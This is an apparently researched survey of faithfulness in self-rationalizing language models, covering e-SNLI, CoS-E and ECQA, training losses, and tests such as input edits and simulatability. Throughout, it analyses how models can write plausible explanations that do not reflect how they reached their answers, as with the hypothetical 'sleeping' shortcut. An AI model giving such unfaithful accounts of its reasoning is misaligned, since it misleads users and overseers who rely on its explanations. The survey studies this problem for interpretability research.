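# Faithfulness of self-rationalizing models trained on human-written explanations

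## What is a self-rationalizing model, and when is its explanation faithful?

A self-rationalizing model is a language model that answers a question and, in the same output, explains its answer in ordinary sentences. People write explanations for thousands of questions with known answers, and the model learns from them to write similar explanations for new questions. Researchers hoped that these explanations would let users see why a model answered as it did. Even an explanation that sounds reasonable does this only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led the model to its answer.

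Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) published *e-SNLI*, a dataset of human explanations for pairs of sentences. In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The correct label is contradiction, and an annotator explained why: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

A self-rationalizing model takes only the two sentences as input and has to produce a single string made up of the label, the word "explanation" and a colon, and then a sentence of its own. For this pair, a model that imitated the annotator perfectly would write "contradiction explanation:" and continue with something close to the annotator's words. Real outputs look much like this. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) give an example in *WT5?!* that they did not pick for its quality. The premise describes a person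 about to roll a bowling ball, and the hypothesis describes a person napping on a couch. Their model answered "contradiction" and explained that nobody can nap and get ready to bowl at the same time.

### The tasks and the models

The task in both examples is natural language inference. Given a premise assumed to be true, the model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, and e-SNLI adds the explanations.

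The other standard task is answering multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The questions come from CommonsenseQA, and the human explanations come from a companion dataset, CoS-E. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, follow one item through their experiments: "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Their model chose "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The answer is right, and the explanation is fluent and on topic, but it does little more than restate the answer.

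The bowling and hamburger outputs both come from versions of T5, a language model from Google. T5 is a text-to-text model, which means that its input and output are text for every task. To classify a film review, it writes a word such as "negative", whereas an older classifier would have assigned a score to each class. Google first trained T5 on a large scrape of web text. Other researchers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on examples of one task, so that the correct output becomes more probable. Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned most of their CoS-E models in under an hour each, on one graphics card.

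With a text-to-text model, self-rationalization takes almost no engineering. Narang and colleagues changed neither the network nor the training procedure. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and lengthened the target text from "negative" to "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the prefix, the same model returns the label alone. The model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, … are the output tokens, the model chooses each token according to the distribution

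p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The same weights produce both the label and the explanation. In this arrangement the label comes first and the explanation also depends on it, though other systems write the explanation first. The formula has no term for whether the explanation describes the computation that picked the label.

The models in the founding work varied in design and size, but each learned both to answer and to explain. The 2018 model of Camburu and colleagues was a recurrent network, an older type, with a separate component for writing the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues used T5 with 220 million parameters, and Narang and colleagues used both that version and one with 11 billion. A pipeline instead divides the two jobs between separately trained models. The first writes an explanation from the input, and the second reads only that explanation and picks the answer.

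### Why the explanations are in free text

Many explanation methods are extractive, meaning they only mark words in the input. This is often enough for a film review. A reader who sees "the acting was terrible" marked knows why the review counts as negative.

Inference and commonsense questions are harder to explain by marking parts of the input, because part of the reason lies outside it. Narang and colleagues give the example of a city government that denied protesters a permit "because they feared violence". The word "they" refers to the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters. The sentence doesn't state that fact, so there are no words in it to mark as the reason.

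Camburu and colleagues point out that marked words also don't show how the words relate to each other. Suppose a method marks "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". The reader cannot tell whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it connected those two words at all. A sentence can state the relation and its direction, which is why researchers are interested in free-text explanations, written in the explainer's own words.

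Free-text explanations are harder to check, though. An extractive explanation makes a claim about particular words in the input, so we can test it by erasing those words and seeing whether the model's answer changes, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that free-text explanations do not allow this test. For example, the human explanation of the hamburger item relies on the phrase "a good time", which cannot be erased from the question because it does not appear there.

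### Faithfulness and plausibility

The field still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions of plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. One of their examples of the gap between the two closely resembles a self-rationalizing model. It is a text generator that learns from human explanations to write explanations of a model's decisions. They write that plausibility dominates in this case and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Narang and colleagues concede that their own system could simply make up an explanation that sounds reasonable.

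A hypothetical example shows the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Suppose a model has learned from its training data to answer contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", whatever the premise. Given the premise "A man plays a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", it correctly answers contradiction. If it explains, "A man cannot play a guitar while he sleeps", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the model did not use the premise to reach its answer. If it instead writes, "The second sentence has the word 'sleeping' in it", the explanation is faithful, even though it is a bad reason for the answer, since the premise could have described a sleeping man.

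The habit is plausible. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SNLI in which "sleeping" appeared mostly in contradictions and a model that saw only the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right, about twice the rate expected from guessing among three labels.

The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because one that looked wrong would at least put the judge on guard.

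Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information and will not match the computation on some inputs. Under a yes-or-no standard, one such input disqualifies a method, and critics can nearly always find one. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. For the model with the "sleeping" habit, this would mean separating the items that contain the word from the rest, where its explanations might be perfectly good. They left formalizing this graded notion as an open problem, and six years later *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the reasoning text of newer models, still finds no consensus definition.

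The most worked-out recent proposal comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call an explanation faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation, that is, a simplified account that gets the important causes and their relations right. It need not put every internal step into words. They break this down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the steps in the explanation make a difference to the answer.
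- Causal dependence: the answer really rests on those steps, and other factors did not settle it.
- Completeness: the explanation leaves out no critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the normal standards of its subject, such as logic or law.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions because a model can reason incorrectly, and a faithful explanation should then include the incorrect reasoning, like the sentence about the word "sleeping". Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that soundness is not a strict requirement, but shortly afterward they describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. The older definition avoids this problem by treating the quality of the reasoning as a matter of plausibility.

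Their conditions also need some adapting, because Barez and colleagues write about chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. With chain-of-thought, one can alter a step and see whether the answer changes. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot influence it, so relevance and dependence have to mean that the answer depended on the factors the explanation names.

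### Why faithfulness can be tested only indirectly

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg's reason is that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, there are no correct explanations to compare it with. Annotators can explain why a hypothesis contradicts a premise, but they don't know why a particular network predicted a contradiction.

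Comparing the model's explanation with a human one therefore does not measure faithfulness. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider a case where the correct label is A but the model predicts B. A score for overlap with the human text will then favor an explanation that argues for A, even though the model answered B. *CAuSE* (2025), which studies classifiers of images and text, explicitly uses human explanations as a stand-in for the unavailable "oracle" explanations of the classifier's decisions.

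Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, show that the text alone cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. They alter a model's stored fact that Paris is the capital of France, changing the capital to Berlin in one version and London in another. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, though the question, answer and explanation are identical. The experimenters know the cause of each answer because they planted it, which is not the case for an ordinary model. Looking inside the model is of limited help so far. *RFEval* observes that a complete account would have to interpret such things as all of the network's activation values, which people cannot read.

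Researchers can derive something that should hold if an explanation is faithful, then check whether it does. A failed check is evidence against the explanation, but a passed check doesn't show that it is faithful. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, rather than faithfulness. An answer and an explanation can be consistent even if they come from parts of the network that share no parameters. On their account, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

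Tests of internal association examine how the model produces its label and its explanation. If the explanation reports what led to the label, then whatever disturbs one should disturb the other, and the input words that matter for the label should also matter for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced tests of both expectations, and they likewise present the association as only a necessary property. In the invented case, the label depends on "sleeping" alone and the explanation also depends on "guitar", a mismatch that such a test could detect.

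Other tests use an observer, either a person or a second model, who tries to predict the first model's answer with and without the explanation. Hase and colleagues built a measure on this idea and corrected for explanations that simply reveal the answer. The sentence about the guitar would score well on these tests, because an observer who read it would correctly predict contradiction. The observer would go wrong only when applying the same reasoning to a new item, such as one about a man asleep in bed.

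A last group of tests edits the input. In the version Parcalabescu and Frank describe, the experimenter inserts a word or two, and the explanation counts as unfaithful if the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the insertion. A failure is not quite conclusive, because the inserted word may have shifted the model's focus to another part of the input, which then decided the answer. This version also considers only edits that change the answer, so it could easily miss the model with the "sleeping" habit. That model is exposed by an edit that should change the answer but doesn't. If the man is instead in bed with his eyes closed, the label is still contradiction. A reader could not predict this from the explanation about the guitar, but could from the absurd one about the word "sleeping".

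## Where do the human explanations come from?

Crowd workers wrote most of the explanations that self-rationalizing models learn to imitate. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets with textual explanations and found that more than 90% relied on human annotators. The founding experiments trained models on two of these datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E, so the instructions given to the crowd workers shaped what the models wrote.

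### e-SNLI

The sentence pairs in e-SNLI come from the original SNLI corpus, and the explanations were added later. According to the paper on *NILE* (2020), a system trained on e-SNLI, crowd workers for SNLI read a photograph's caption, which became the premise, and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels. So a pair is generally labeled a contradiction because a worker was asked to write one. An easy way to contradict a caption is to say that the person in it is asleep, which may be why "sleeping" predicts that label.

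Camburu and colleagues paid 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to explain these pairs. Each worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. The workers wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair, about 608,000 in all.

Workers first highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them. For entailment, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction, at least one in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. The explanation also had to include some words that the worker had not highlighted, because Camburu and colleagues thought a correct explanation should connect the key words rather than list them.

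e-SNLI asked annotators for self-contained explanations, which make sense to someone who has not read the premise and hypothesis. It preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women."

In one good example, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing", and the label is neutral. The worker wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother," which identifies both assumptions that the hypothesis adds.

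The bad explanations often copied the two sentences into a stock phrase, such as "[entire premise] implies [entire hypothesis]". One example would be "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck implies a man is touching a truck", which gives no reason. Camburu and colleagues listed such phrases, searched the whole dataset for close matches and had workers replace the matching explanations, which made up 11% of the total. An accepted explanation can still closely resemble these phrases. The one they print for the same pair of sentences is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

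Camburu et al. graded a random sample of 1,000 e-SNLI explanations themselves, with partial credit for incomplete ones. The error rate was 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. Entailment explanations had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not contain, whereas one good reason was enough for the other labels. Workers had an incentive to write little and often gave only one reason. Many entailed hypotheses also nearly repeat part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

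Some e-SNLI explanations still copied the premise or hypothesis after the dataset was cleaned. *NILE* dropped every training item whose explanation contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis, which left about 532,000 of the 549,367 items. e-SNLI is still in use despite this copying, and in 2026 Sun used its highlighted words as the gold standard for explanations that mark parts of the input.

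### CoS-E

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected CoS-E in a similar way but with fewer rules. Workers saw a CommonsenseQA question, the answer choices and the correct answer. The prompt was "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the correct answer from the dataset, not a model's prediction.

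The workers highlighted words in the question and then wrote a short explanation. An automatic check rejected explanations that were shorter than four words or copied from the question or the choices. Only one worker explained each item, so there was no second explanation for comparison. Rajani and colleagues later had workers replace explanations like "[answer] is the only option that is correct".

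CoS-E has two versions because CommonsenseQA itself changed, from three answer choices to five. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the following figures for the two main datasets:

| Dataset | Answer choices | Items with explanations (training / validation / test) | Average explanation, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 3 | 549,367 / 9,842 / 9,824 | 12.4 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 3 | 7,610 / 950 / none | 12.7 |
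| CoS-E v1.11 | 5 | 9,741 / 1,221 / none | 7.0 |

One good explanation in CoS-E is for a question about why people could not understand a drunk man. The correct choice is "slurred speech", and the worker's explanation, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking," supplies a general fact that the question leaves out.

Many others only repeat the answer. In version 1.0, 58% of the explanations contain the correct choice. Some mention the wrong choices, because workers sometimes explained an answer by ruling out the alternatives. Rajani and colleagues took this as a sign that even people find many of the questions hard to reason about. They acknowledged that many explanations were still noisy after their checks, but considered them good enough to train a language model.

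Version 1.11 is much worse. Narang and colleagues found a question that asks what a girl thought boys had. The answer is "cooties", and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Another question asks what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", and the explanation is "health complications".

Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 134 copies of "health complications" in version 1.11 of CoS-E, along with 529 copies of "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", which they attribute to a single worker. Variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear another 522 times. Together these three account for about 11% of the version's 10,962 explanations. When Narang and colleagues had raters judge whether the human explanations supported the answers, 16 out of 100 passed for CoS-E, compared with 78 out of 100 for e-SNLI.

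In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted all 1,221 validation explanations in version 1.11 by hand. They judged that 88.45% added no background knowledge that would help someone understand the answer. For example, one worker wrote "This word is most relevant" to explain why a person would like a large house. One researcher did most of the sorting. Three colleagues labeled 100 of the items and agreed with each other moderately well about which ones added background knowledge.

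Wiegreffe and colleagues did not see these problems in version 1.0, so they ran their experiments on both versions. Results from version 1.11 alone need more caution, because a model that imitates its training text well will also learn to write some of the nonsense. Low similarity to the human explanations may therefore be a good sign.

### ECQA and ComVE

ECQA, from 2021, provides new explanations for the same 10,962 questions as CoS-E v1.11. According to *LLMCheckup* (2024), each item has reasons for the correct choice, reasons against the incorrect ones and a free-text explanation. Sun and colleagues compared the two datasets on 120 questions, and annotators found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) treats ECQA as the replacement for CoS-E, whose explanations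 it describes as too noisy.

Sun and colleagues found that ECQA's explanations always discuss the correct choice first. Unless the sentences are shuffled, a model that reads them could find the answer from their order, without using the reasons they give.

ComVE is a dataset about statements that violate common sense. Wang, Liang and colleagues used it for a public competition, described in *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020). Each item has two similarly worded statements, and the system must find the one that doesn't make sense. It must then choose the best of three reasons or, in another subtask, write a reason itself (*ECNU-SenseMaker at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, 2020). In an example from *CS-NET at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020), the statement that doesn't make sense involves orange juice on cereal, and the reason is that orange juice doesn't taste good on it.

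### The workers justified answers they had not chosen

In both e-SNLI and CoS-E, workers knew the correct answer before writing their explanations. Each explanation is therefore an argument for that answer and doesn't have to describe how the worker or anyone else would have reached it. Camburu and colleagues wanted e-SNLI to answer the question "Why is a pair of sentences in a relation of entailment, neutrality, or contradiction?" That question is about the two sentences, not about how a person would choose a label.

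The difference may be small for easy items. Most people who read that a man is holding a stick would conclude for themselves that he is not empty-handed and give the stick as their reason. But Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the procedure assumes the worker agrees with the label, and cite studies of natural language inference in which this assumption fails. An explanation from an unsure worker may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They recommend having the same person choose and explain the label. Where this is impractical, the form should at least include a question about whether the worker agrees with the label.

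For example, the question in one ECQA item is where adults use glue sticks. The correct choice is "office", and the wrong choices include "classroom" and "at school". To reject these, the worker wrote, "Adults don't go to classroom and school," which is false because teachers do. It is hard to believe that anyone would choose "office" for this reason, and the worker seems to have written it because the task required a reason against each wrong choice.

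### Most e-SNLI explanations follow a few patterns

Cleaning left e-SNLI with few explanations that copied whole sentences, but the remaining ones still resembled each other. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) lists 28 common templates, each tied to one label, such as "X is a type of Y" for entailment, "not all X are Y" for neutral, and "cannot be X and Y at the same time" for contradiction. The instructions did not impose any of these templates. The researchers consider them a natural result of the task, since there are a limited number of ways to say that one short sentence follows from another.

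*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the list covers 97.4% of the explanations in the training set. This matches a narrower result in the 2019 paper, where the researchers discarded 2.6% of the items in an experiment on the SNLI test set because the model's explanation neither matched a template nor contained a negation. That result concerns text from a model, and it counts any explanation with the word "not" as covered, so the templates alone may cover less of the human text. The list is also broad, since one entailment template is just "X is Y", which fits a great many English sentences.

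The workers did not all write the same thing, however. Camburu and colleagues compared the third explanation of each test pair with the first two using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100, and got only 22.5. People who use the same few patterns can still fill them with different words or reasons.

Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that templates are not a defect in themselves. "Not every patient is a man" follows a template, but it correctly explains why surgery on a patient need not be surgery on a man. In their view, if people naturally explain a task in a fixed form, researchers should accept the form and document it.

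Templates are a problem for faithfulness because, once a model has a label, it can simply pick a matching template and insert a phrase from each sentence. The bowling explanation from Narang and colleagues' model, that a person cannot be napping and getting ready to bowl at the same time, follows the contradiction template exactly. A model could write it by comparing the two activities or by reacting only to the word "napping". The fixed patterns also let a reader guess the label from the explanation, and Atanasova and colleagues later used them to rebuild inputs for a test of faithfulness.

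### No explanation describes a model or defends a wrong answer

The workers never saw a model's output, so their explanations could not describe how a model behaves. The e-SNLI rules even excluded some explanations that would be accurate for a model that relies on a shortcut. A faithful explanation from the hypothetical model that relies on the word "sleeping" would mention that word and ignore the premise. A worker could not have submitted this for a contradiction, because the form required a highlighted word in both sentences. The training data therefore contain many examples of how to connect the premise to the hypothesis but, by design, hardly any of how to report a shortcut.

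The workers also explained only correct answers. In 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović knew of no dataset with free-text explanations for other labels, and they suggested collecting such explanations as an additional training signal. ECQA is a partial exception because its workers argued against the wrong choices, but they did not explain why someone might pick one.

Self-rationalizing models sometimes pick wrong answers and then generate explanations for them. The T5 models of Wiegreffe and colleagues got about 9% of the labels wrong on e-SNLI and 44% of the answers wrong on CoS-E v1.11. These models were trained only on explanations of correct answers, so they are likely to justify wrong answers in the same style.

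An early model by Camburu and colleagues used the usual "just because" pattern to explain a wrong label. The premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street, facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but the model answered neutral and explained that standing in the middle of a street doesn't mean posing for a picture. Camburu and colleagues infer that the network chose neutral because it missed the words "facing the camera". This may be right, but it assumes that the explanation is faithful. The network could also have chosen neutral for an unrelated reason and then filled in the pattern that goes with that label.

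## What does training on human explanations reward?

Training changes a model's parameters so that the human-written output becomes more probable. Suppose a training item has the input x, the correct answer y and the human explanation e. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y).

The answer loss, −log p(y | x), is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The explanation loss, −log p(e | x, y), is small when the model gives the annotator's exact words a high probability, given the input and the correct answer. For T5, which writes the answer and then the explanation, the sum of these two losses is the ordinary training loss, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, each given the text before it.

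The explanation loss is also a sum, over the tokens e₁, …, eₙ of the annotator's text:

−log p(e | x, y) = −Σₜ log p(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁).

At each position, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token the annotator wrote next. Two networks that assign the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if they compute their answers quite differently.

Because the explanation loss adds up over many words, it is usually much larger than the answer loss. The 2018 model of Camburu and colleagues had a perplexity of 10.58, which means that it typically gave the annotator's next word a probability of about one in eleven. At that rate, a twelve-word explanation has a loss of about 28. They therefore weighted the two parts:

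L = α · (answer loss) + (1 − α) · (explanation loss).

They tried values of the weight α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy. Hase and colleagues also tuned the weight for accuracy and settled on 0.5. So faithfulness didn't affect the choice of weight either.

### Two models with the same loss

Take the earlier pair in which a man plays a guitar on a stage and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping". Suppose the annotator wrote, "A man cannot play a guitar while he sleeps." One model reaches its answer by comparing the two sentences. Another answers contradiction because it has found the word "sleeping". Both give the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the annotator's sentence a probability of 0.01. With natural logarithms, the loss for each model is

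−log 0.95 − log 0.01 ≈ 0.05 + 4.61 = 4.66.

(A probability of 0.01 is high for a whole sentence. If the sentence has twelve tokens, the model gives each one about 0.68 on average.)

The next training step may change the two networks differently, but it pushes both toward the annotator's sentence. Suppose the model with the shortcut starts to mention the shortcut in its explanations. It shifts some probability to "The second sentence has the word 'sleeping' in it", and the probability of the annotator's sentence falls to 0.005, which raises the loss to about 5.35. Training then pushes the model away from the faithful explanation and back toward the plausible one.

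SNLI makes this shortcut easy to learn. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) identified the link between "sleeping" and contradiction. In the roughly 134,000 training pairs analyzed in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), 84% of hypotheses containing "sleeping" were labeled contradiction. The figure was 91% when GPT-4 wrote the hypotheses from the instructions given to the crowd workers.

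In the remaining 16% of the SNLI cases, the shortcut gives the wrong label, so the answer loss is high and training favors a model that compares the sentences. This pushes the model toward better answers and may remove the shortcut, but it doesn't train a model that keeps the shortcut to mention it.

The explanation loss does force the model to use the premise. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict labels from the hypothesis alone and another to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. On the same 100 test items, they counted 66 correct labels but only about 7 correct explanations. They concluded that spurious correlations make it much harder to produce correct explanations than correct labels. But a self-rationalizing model could still choose its label from the hypothesis alone and use the premise only when it writes its explanation. In the example, "sleeping" would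 determine the label before the model used the guitar.

### Why the explanations might be faithful anyway

Training on human explanations may still produce faithful ones. The same network produces the answer and the explanation, and reusing a computation may be easier to learn than building a second one. If the network has already computed that people don't play guitars in their sleep, that information is available when it generates the explanation. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) make a related argument in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*. They call explanations from self-rationalizing models "arguably more faithful" than ones added afterward, because they are intrinsic to the model.

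Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such arguments without a test. Their example is attention, the weights that set how much a network draws on each input word. Some researchers considered these weights inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues worry more specifically that a self-rationalizing model with far more parameters than it needs could learn to label and to imitate explanations equally well without sharing information between the two tasks. But their tests found an association between T5's labeling and its explanations, so the worry doesn't seem to describe that model fully.

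A model that has learned the task itself may have the same reasons as the annotators. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy items, which a simple classifier got right from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences got 93.4% of the easy items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. The drop suggests that the model relied heavily on shortcuts. But even its score on the hard items was well above the roughly one third of SNLI that can be got right by always guessing the most common label, so it had probably also learned something about how the sentences relate. These models did not write explanations. If a self-rationalizing model is a similar mixture, some of its explanations may be faithful and others not, and both kinds may read equally well.

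### The model trains on correct answers but explains its own

The annotators explained only correct answers, so the y in p(e | x, y) is always correct during training. When the model later answers wrongly, it has to generate an explanation from a combination of input and label that did not appear in training.

A model asked to explain a wrong answer could invent an argument for it or fall back on the reasons for the correct one. The second happened in *LIREx* (2020), a natural language inference system with a component that receives a label and marks the words in the hypothesis that support it. When no words clearly supported the label, the component tended to mark words that supported the correct label instead. *LIREx* calls this behavior unexpected but preferable, which makes sense if the aim is to get the right label. But if the label were the model's own prediction, the marked words would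 be reasons for an answer the model didn't give.

Evaluations of explanations have often left out items the model answered incorrectly. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test items, but counted only the 80 for which their model had predicted the correct label. They judged 34.68% of those explanations correct. Marasović and colleagues showed human raters only items the model had answered correctly. Their automatic scoring gave zero to every explanation of a wrong answer, following an earlier benchmark whose designers expected such explanations to be false. *ZARA* (2023), a later study of self-rationalization in small models, notes that rating only correctly answered items may overstate the quality of the explanations.

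This is the wrong selection for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg say that an evaluation should cover both correct and incorrect predictions, and that relying on correct labels biases it toward plausibility. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer would expose the mistake, so it would usually be a bad argument. It might also be the most useful explanation the model could give, because a user who saw the mistake would know not to rely on the answer.

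Training on faithful explanations of the model's own answers would address this problem, but none are available. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore constructs "pseudo-faithful" explanations, which are more likely to pass tests of faithfulness.

### WT5 and the number of explanations it needed

WT5, short for "Why, T5?", is Narang and colleagues' version of T5 with the "explain" prefix. The 11-billion-parameter model got 92.3% of the e-SNLI labels right, slightly above the previous best of 91.6%.

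Crowd workers saw an input, the predicted label and an explanation, and judged whether the explanation supported the label. Five workers rated each of 100 explanations per dataset, and an explanation passed if a majority said it did. On e-SNLI, 90 of the model's explanations passed, compared with 78 of the human-written ones in the dataset. On CoS-E, 30 passed, compared with 16. With only 100 items, each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 points, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain.

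A model trained to imitate human explanations can write better ones than the people it imitates. For CoS-E, Narang and colleagues attribute this to the many nonsensical explanations in the dataset. More generally, a model that always picks the most probable next token will tend to follow what annotators usually wrote and leave out one person's careless mistake. That would make its explanations more convincing but no more informative about how it chose its answers.

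Narang and colleagues then kept all the labels but removed most of the explanations. With only 100 explanations left, the model's e-SNLI explanations became less similar to the human ones but still scored above the best earlier result, and its accuracy hardly changed. On CoS-E, neither score changed much. The researchers also read the CoS-E explanations and found that the model trained on 100 explanations wrote about as well as the model trained on the full set.

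The model could explain answers in a task for which it had seen no explanations. Narang and colleagues trained it on e-SNLI with explanations and on CoS-E questions with answers only. It produced explanations for most CoS-E questions, though not reliably. In one example, which they picked for its quality, it answered that you can get a bass fiddle at a music store and explained that a bass fiddle is an instrument.

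Marasović and colleagues trained models on only 48 examples for each of four tasks, with both answers and explanations limited to those 48. Three of the tasks came from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. The fourth, from the SBIC dataset, was to decide whether a social media post is offensive. They also tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, by putting 28 to 45 examples in its input without further training.

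Crowd workers answered the question "Does the explanation justify the answer?" with yes, weak yes, weak no or no, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The table gives accuracy followed by this plausibility score:

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 variants, 2.8 billion parameters | 87.4 / 41.6 | 65.9 / 34.2 | 89.0 / 33.4 | 71.7 / 64.2 |
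| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 65.4 / 42.4 | 60.6 / 45.1 | 74.0 / 42.2 | 74.2 / 72.7 |
| Human annotators | – / 77.4 | – / 70.9 | – / 77.2 | – / 79.8 |

The average plausibility was 43.4 for the T5 variants, 50.6 for GPT-3 and 76.3 for the human explanations. Within the T5 family, going from about 200 million to 2.8 billion parameters raised plausibility by 14.8 points on average. But GPT-3 gave less accurate answers than the largest T5 variant on three of the four tasks, and its explanations were still at least as plausible on all of them. Being good at a task and being good at writing explanations for it are at least partly separate skills. (The comparison is not exact, because each model's ratings cover only items that it answered correctly.)

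If 48 or 100 examples are enough, the model must have learned most of what it needs to write such explanations before training on them. The examples mainly teach it what form an explanation should take. In principle, they could also bring out an existing ability to report its own computation. But the model's earlier training was on web text, in which people give reasons for their own conclusions, and such text would teach it what good reasons sound like whether or not it had that ability.

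Narang and colleagues describe their results as human or superhuman performance at explaining, but in the same paper they call the approach "only a surface-level improvement of interpretability", since the model's explanations could still be made up. They add that people's explanations aren't guaranteed to be genuine either.

### What BLEU and ratings of support measure

BLEU, which scores shared word sequences, compares the model's explanation with the one an annotator wrote for the correct answer. Like the loss, it doesn't measure whether the explanation matches how the model reached its answer. For the guitar pair, the two hypothetical models would get the same score if they wrote the same sentence, and the model that used the word "sleeping" would get a lower score if it wrote that instead.

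BLEU is not a very good measure of plausibility either. Explanations from the 2018 model of Camburu and colleagues scored 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 between annotators, but about two-thirds of the ones the researchers graded were wrong. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task. Narang and colleagues wrote some CoS-E explanations themselves, and these scored 0.51, compared with 5.17 for their largest model. They suspected that the model had picked up "spurious characteristics" of the dataset's explanations.

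Other automatic scores have similar problems. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations about images, found that such scores correlate only weakly with human judgment. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), one model added details to its explanations that came from neither the image nor the text, and the automatic scores did not reveal this. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose not to report BLEU because they judged that it measures neither plausibility nor faithfulness.

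Asking people whether an explanation supports the label is better in one respect. Narang and colleagues showed raters the label that the model had predicted, so the raters should have rejected an argument for a different label. But this let them judge only whether the explanation was a good argument for the predicted label. Ratings may also reflect more than the quality of the argument, since Hase and colleagues found that they go up when an explanation gives away the answer.

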